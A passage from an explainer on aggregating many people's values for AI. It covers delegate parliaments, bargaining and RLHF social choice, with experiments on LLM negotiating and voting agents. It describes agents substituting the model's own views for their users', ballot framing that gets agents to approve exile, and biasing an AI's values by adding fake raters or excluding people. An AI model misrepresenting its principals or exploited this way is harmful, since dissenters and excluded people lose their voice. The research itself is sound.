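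A more useful test might be whether Bo would still want the higher water level if it did Emil no harm. If not, the wish is really about Emil. This test catches disguised malice but not indifference. If Ada wants Emil's house demolished to improve her view, she would want it demolished whoever lived there. Emil therefore needs a guaranteed minimum outcome, or a right to his house, as well as influence over wishes about him.

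What people do in their private domains can still affect others. Emil's irrigation may dry up Dina's spring, and even people in separate worlds have to share energy and materials. Somebody has to divide these resources before anyone can have a private domain, and a majority that controlled the division could leave Emil with too little to live on.

Children make the boundary harder to draw. An infant can't approve of its parents' plans, and an AI can't extrapolate what the infant would want as an adult without assuming some upbringing, which is what is in dispute. If the child's only protection is its parents' concern, they can raise it as they like, including in ways the adult may deeply resent. An independent delegate for each child could overrule the parents on religion or schooling.

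Children born after the AI starts would have even less protection under Kosoy's plan, which gives delegates only to people alive at that time. Kosoy argues that the AI can reliably identify only existing people, and that only they need to agree to its launch. Future people would still do well if existing people cared about them.

Minds that the AI creates are in the same position. Cederborg's modified parliament would ignore a fanatic's wish to torment them if the fanatic's aim was to hurt a heretic who cared about them. But if the fanatic just enjoyed tormenting new minds, the wish might not be about any existing person, so the parliament might not ignore it. Kosoy acknowledged that people could fill their private utopias with low-status inhabitants to lord over, and accepted this as bad but better than a misaligned AI killing everyone.

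A designer could give every new mind the same guaranteed minimum as everyone else. Bo could then create ten minds, each entitled to 10 units of water, and use up the whole reservoir. To prevent this, the designer could require Bo to use his own share to provide for any minds he creates. With 20 units, he could create one mind and keep the minimum of 10 for himself.

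## Tests of AI systems that represent or combine many people's views

Nobody has tested the whole procedure, because nobody can yet build a delegate that accurately represents what a person would want after ideal reflection. Researchers have tested parts of it with language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Some experiments resemble a parliament of delegates much more closely than others.

### Agents that speak for absent people

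Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built it during the 2026 Cooperative AI Research Fellowship. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of their views (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *Habermolt*). On a schedule set by the user, the agent looks through the open questions, joins the ones it thinks it knows enough about, and writes a short opinion. Agents can also propose statements for the whole group to adopt. Every agent ranks all the statements, and the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options in pairs, picks the winner. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

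The agents vote on behalf of real people but don't bargain, so they can't trade a concession on one question for support on another. The winning statement also doesn't take anything from anyone. The Schulze method meets the Condorcet criterion, so a statement that a majority of agents rank first always wins.

Low and colleagues didn't measure how dissenters fared, but one of their comparisons gives a hint. They tried ten ways of producing a group statement and had other language models judge which statement fitted each user better. Habermolt's own method beat a simple AI summary of the majority's position in 62% or 93% of comparisons, depending on the judge. Another method used a prompt to generate candidate statements of positions that a large minority or slim majority held passionately. Agents then ranked these candidates, and the winners beat the summary in only 14% or 23% of comparisons.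 These scores count users equally, so a statement can score well even if a minority detests it.

Low and Duys add in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that the process tends to favour bland statements that nobody objects to. A dissenter may find a bland statement easier to accept, but it leaves the real decision to whoever has to apply it.

The bargaining models assume that delegates represent people faithfully. As a rough check, Low and colleagues measured the similarity between opinions on the same question, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649, although only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase. Agents with longer memories of their users didn't write more distinctive opinions. These results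 suggest that the agents partly replaced their users' views with the language model's own, which would be worst for people with unusual views.

Users could correct their agents, but of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only eight revised one. Some of the eight toned down claims that their agent had made too strongly. An agent's questions can also influence its user's answers. Low and Duys give the example of a parent who leans towards banning social media for under-15s when asked about children's mental health, but against a ban when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

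Mistakes like these do little damage on a discussion site, but they could do much more under the lottery baseline. There, other delegates would make concessions to a delegate that mistakenly represented its person as wanting heretics punished.

### Stronger and weaker negotiators

Delegates may also differ in skill. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents haggled over employees' belongings and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In a parallel experiment, which the company kept secret from the participants, some people's agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model, and others' ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with the stronger model got better outcomes. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 employees took part in December 2025, and that those with weaker agents didn't realise they were losing out. They therefore had no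 reason to ask for better agents.

In *Project Deal*, both sides had to consent to each sale, so a weak agent could get a poor price but nobody could outvote it. In the standard model of bargaining under majority rule, proposers choose partners who demand less, so a weak agent might join more coalitions but get less from each one. The experiment couldn't test this because its agents didn't vote.

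Even capable agents may not use what they know about the other side to their advantage, as an idealised delegate would. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told negotiating agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this early and accurately, but it didn't reliably get them better deals. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers, and much less on how much each side valued what they were negotiating over.

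### Agents that vote on who loses

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) used a setup closer to the formal models. One language model played three representatives, each instructed to get the most for its own group. One representative chose a single final offer from a list of plans, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

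In 12 games that GPT-4.1 played, three groups had conflicting interests, but every list of plans included one that would leave all three better off than the fallback. Ali ran two versions of each game under each voting rule, for 24 final votes per rule. Under majority rule, 15 offers passed, each leaving at least one group worse off than its fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both left all three groups better off.

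This matches the prediction that majorities exclude people, and the losses here were real ones, since the excluded group ended up below its fallback. The result under unanimity is further from the theory, which predicts immediate agreement. Ali examined what went wrong in a second set of games with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B. In one of them, the proposer had these options:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Second group | Third group |
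|---|---|---|---|
| The second representative's request | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| The proposer's actual offer | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another plan on the list | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer offered a plan that would have given its own group 77, but the second representative voted no, and all three groups got the fallback. A proposer that anticipated this vote would have offered the third plan, which gives its own group 57 and every group more than the fallback.

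In all 60 games of this kind, the representative whose group stood to lose had asked for a plan that would help everybody, but only six games ended with such a plan. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups each plan would help, the number rose to 31, about what it would have been if the proposer had chosen plans at random. Across both versions, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the threatened representative voted down all 83 that would have made its group lose points. The vetoes prevented losses, but the groups missed most of the possible gains because the proposals were poor. Both models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may not make such poor proposals.

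In another experiment, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds and could pass laws to exile one another. Laws could also limit catches or redistribute savings. The agents wrote them as short computer programs and voted on them by majority, and the software carried out any that passed. Each agent needed seven units a round from its catch or savings, and an agent that fell short dropped out permanently. In the harshest setting, the lake's sustainable catch eventually fell to 28 units a round, enough for only four agents.

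The agents hardly ever exiled anyone, although four self-interested agents would be expected to exile the fifth. Across all settings, 17% of proposals would have exiled an agent named on the ballot, and fewer than 2% of those passed. In the harshest setting, the agents whom such a law would have spared voted for it only 18% of the time. Part of the reason may be that agents proposed exiling too many members at once, since 91 of the 118 such laws in that setting would have removed two or more. Only one of the 40 groups in that setting reached the end without anyone starving. It had exiled four of its five members, including the law's author, and three of those four had voted for the law.

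This reluctance depended heavily on how the ballot described the law. Rehm put slightly different versions of one exile law to many voters. When the ballot named an agent to be exiled immediately, voters approved the law 8% of the time. When it named nobody and the exile would happen in a later round, they approved it 55% of the time. Two thirds of the voters' explanations for the delayed version mentioned the removal, so most of them had understood what the law would do. An agenda setter like Fay could exploit this by proposing a loss that starts next year and falls on someone the rules will pick out later. The formal models don't include this danger because their delegates respond only to outcomes, regardless of how a proposal describes them.

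The prompt also affected whether agents protected their own interests. In a separate test under the harshest conditions, agents accepted their own exile 91% of the time if the prompt included a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time if it included one about self-interest. Whoever writes the instructions for Emil's delegate could therefore decide whether it defends Emil at all. When agents voted on exiling another agent, a statement about procedure changed their votes more than a statement about harm. Approval fell by 28 percentage points when the prompt stated that exile required evidence of a violation and a prior warning, but by only 10 points when it stated that the exiled agent would not survive.

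Shared savings helped more than any of the voting arrangements. When groups in the harshest setting started with 100 units in a shared treasury, they almost stopped proposing exile, and 10 of the 40 groups kept all five members to the end. In the standard bargaining model, a larger surplus doesn't protect anyone, because each delegate always wants more. But these agents seem to have been trying to survive, which made sharing easier once there was enough for everyone.

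*NomicLaw* (2025) gives some evidence on whether AI coalitions last. Its agents proposed and voted on legal rules that never took effect, and on average they switched their votes in 58% of rounds. Groups that mixed different language models had more fluid coalitions than groups of identical ones, but formed more cohesive blocs. Shifting coalitions would make a permanent minority less likely, though agents may behave differently when they have something to lose.

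None of these voting experiments tests the predicted 60–20–20 split, because Ali's proposers chose from short lists and Rehm's agents managed a lake that could collapse. None of them let one agenda setter make a planned series of offers, as Fay did with the water, or had delegates negotiate under a lottery baseline with someone who sincerely wanted the others to suffer. The predictions of the largest losses therefore remain untested in AI systems.

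### Bargaining inside one model

A single model can also simulate the whole negotiation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* reports a test on 240 decisions that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when the agent can't reach the collaborator. In half the cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved, including the person the rule protects. In the other half, it would bring only a small benefit, and only to the rule-breaker.

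When prompted to simulate a bargain between the people affected, the models matched the researchers' answers in nearly all cases of both kinds. When prompted to follow the rules, they did well only on the second kind. Their success on the second kind is a modest check against expropriation, since the models refused to take from one person merely because another would gain. But none of these cases included a coalition that could outvote anyone, and nobody asked the absent person whether the model had guessed their wishes right.

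The paper's formal target for such bargains is Nash's product of everyone's gains. A program that computes it has to include Nash's condition that nobody ends up below their fallback, because two losses multiply to a positive number. Suppose the five neighbours start with no water and can divide 100 units. An even split gives a product of 20⁵, or 3.2 million. Taking 1,000 units' worth of property each from Dina and Emil, and sharing it and all the water among the other three, gives

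700³ × (−1,000)² = 343 trillion.

Without the condition, the program would choose the second plan.

The list of people matters just as much, because the formula doesn't protect anyone the program leaves out. If the model omits Emil, the product for the remaining four is largest when each gets 25 units, and Emil gets nothing. A moral parliament that computes a Nash bargain between theories needs the same condition and an equally complete list.

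### How pooled ratings can silence 40% of people

Chatbot developers commonly combine people's judgements without negotiation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers. A program then gives each answer a single score that best explains all the raters' choices, and the developer trains the model to produce high-scoring answers.

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B. Sixty always prefer A and 40 always prefer B. The usual formula for the chance that a rater picks A is

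1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the two scores. To match the 60%, the program sets a − b to the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If the model started out giving each answer half of the time and the penalty has strength k, the odds of A after training are 1.5 to the power of 1/k.

| Strength of the penalty, k | Model answers A | Model answers B |
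|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% |

The program counts every rating equally in all four rows, but a weak penalty leaves 40% of the raters with almost no influence on the result.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case in the first row. It shows that, under certain assumptions, a model trained on pooled ratings acts on average as if it drew a random rater for each question and followed that rater's choice. If raters always choose what they prefer and the same pool rates every question, this amounts to a random dictator. It differs from the lottery in parliamentary CEV because the draw affects the model's actual answers and nobody negotiates beforehand. A hostile rater therefore gets only their share of the draws and no concessions from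 frightened opponents.

Under a random dictator, a small group can still do badly if it cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose, since the majority wins most of the draws. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that total welfare can then be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total. They also estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had rated chatbot answers. Pooled training would have left some of these people worse off than a model that chose between answers at random, and so would maximising total welfare.

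Wojtowicz and colleagues could prevent these losses by adding a welfare floor for each person. Average welfare fell as they raised the floor, mainly because of the few people it protected. If the floor is what a person would get from random choices, a model that chooses at random always meets it, so at least one option is acceptable to everyone. Cederborg doubts that such an option exists when the baseline is a world without AI.

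In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) examine a different problem: comparisons may not show how much people care. They define distortion as the best possible average utility divided by the average that a training method achieves. Suppose A is worth 0.1 to each of the 60 raters and nothing to the 40, while B is worth 1 to each of the 40 and nothing to the 60. Always answering A gives an average of 0.06, and always answering B gives 0.4. If everyone consistently picks their favourite, A gets the higher score, so training without a penalty leads to always answering A, and the distortion is 0.4/0.06, or about 6.7.

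Inconsistent raters would actually help here. In the model that Gölz and colleagues use, a person chooses the answer they like better with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(β × the difference in utility)),

where a higher β means more consistent choices. If β is 10, the 60 raters pick A only 73% of the time because they hardly care. A then wins 44% of all comparisons, and B gets the higher score. If β is 100, they almost always pick A, which wins 60%.

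Gölz and colleagues prove that when each rater makes one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about β/2 for large β. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in one-on-one comparisons, achieves this minimum. The distortion of RLHF can be at least twice as large. When training must also keep the model close to its original behaviour, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β or have no upper limit.

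A good guarantee for the average doesn't protect a minority. In the 60/40 case, Nash learning with no limit on how far the model may change also answers A every time, because A beats B. Like other rules that meet the Condorcet criterion, it would give Cederborg's solid majority whatever that majority wanted.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups that the designer names in advance. It does this by letting the model give different people different answers. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with Nash learning. The method works here because two people can drink different coffees, much as Kosoy's procedure lets them live in different worlds. It would help less with the reservoir, because the same sluice gate can't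 be open for Ada and shut for Emil.

### Changing who is counted

All of these methods start from a given set of people. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, notes that somebody must decide who is in that set, how to find out what they value, and how to combine their values. A dishonest designer could count only allies, ask loaded questions, or draw the voting groups to suit one side. Other people could interfere later by forcing rivals to assimilate or by killing them. If an AI follows the values of everyone alive, someone who murders all their opponents leaves it with only their own side's values. Baum warns that such an AI might give people an incentive to do this.

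Much smaller changes could be enough under some rules. In the 60/40 example, leaving out 21 of the raters who prefer A gives B a 40 to 39 majority. Without a penalty, the model then switches from always answering A to always answering B. If it instead gives the answer of a randomly chosen rater, B's share rises only from 40% to 51%.

Adding 21 fake raters who preferred B would also produce a majority of one. Low and Duys acknowledge a similar weakness in Habermolt, where one person could submit several agents. Under the lottery baseline, if a hostile group doubled its share of the delegates, the maximum that everyone else would give up to avoid its first choice would also double.

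Even a unanimity rule protects only the people whose delegates have a vote. If the designers leave Emil out, the other four can agree unanimously to take his water. The parliament can't settle who belongs in it by voting, because someone must first decide who may vote on that question. Baum concludes that designers need an ethical standard that doesn't come from adding up society's values. They could, for example, fix the list of people at a date before anyone knew about the project. Killing a rival after that date would gain nothing if the rival's delegate still voted. But fixing the list wouldn't restore the influence of peoples whose numbers earlier genocides had reduced.
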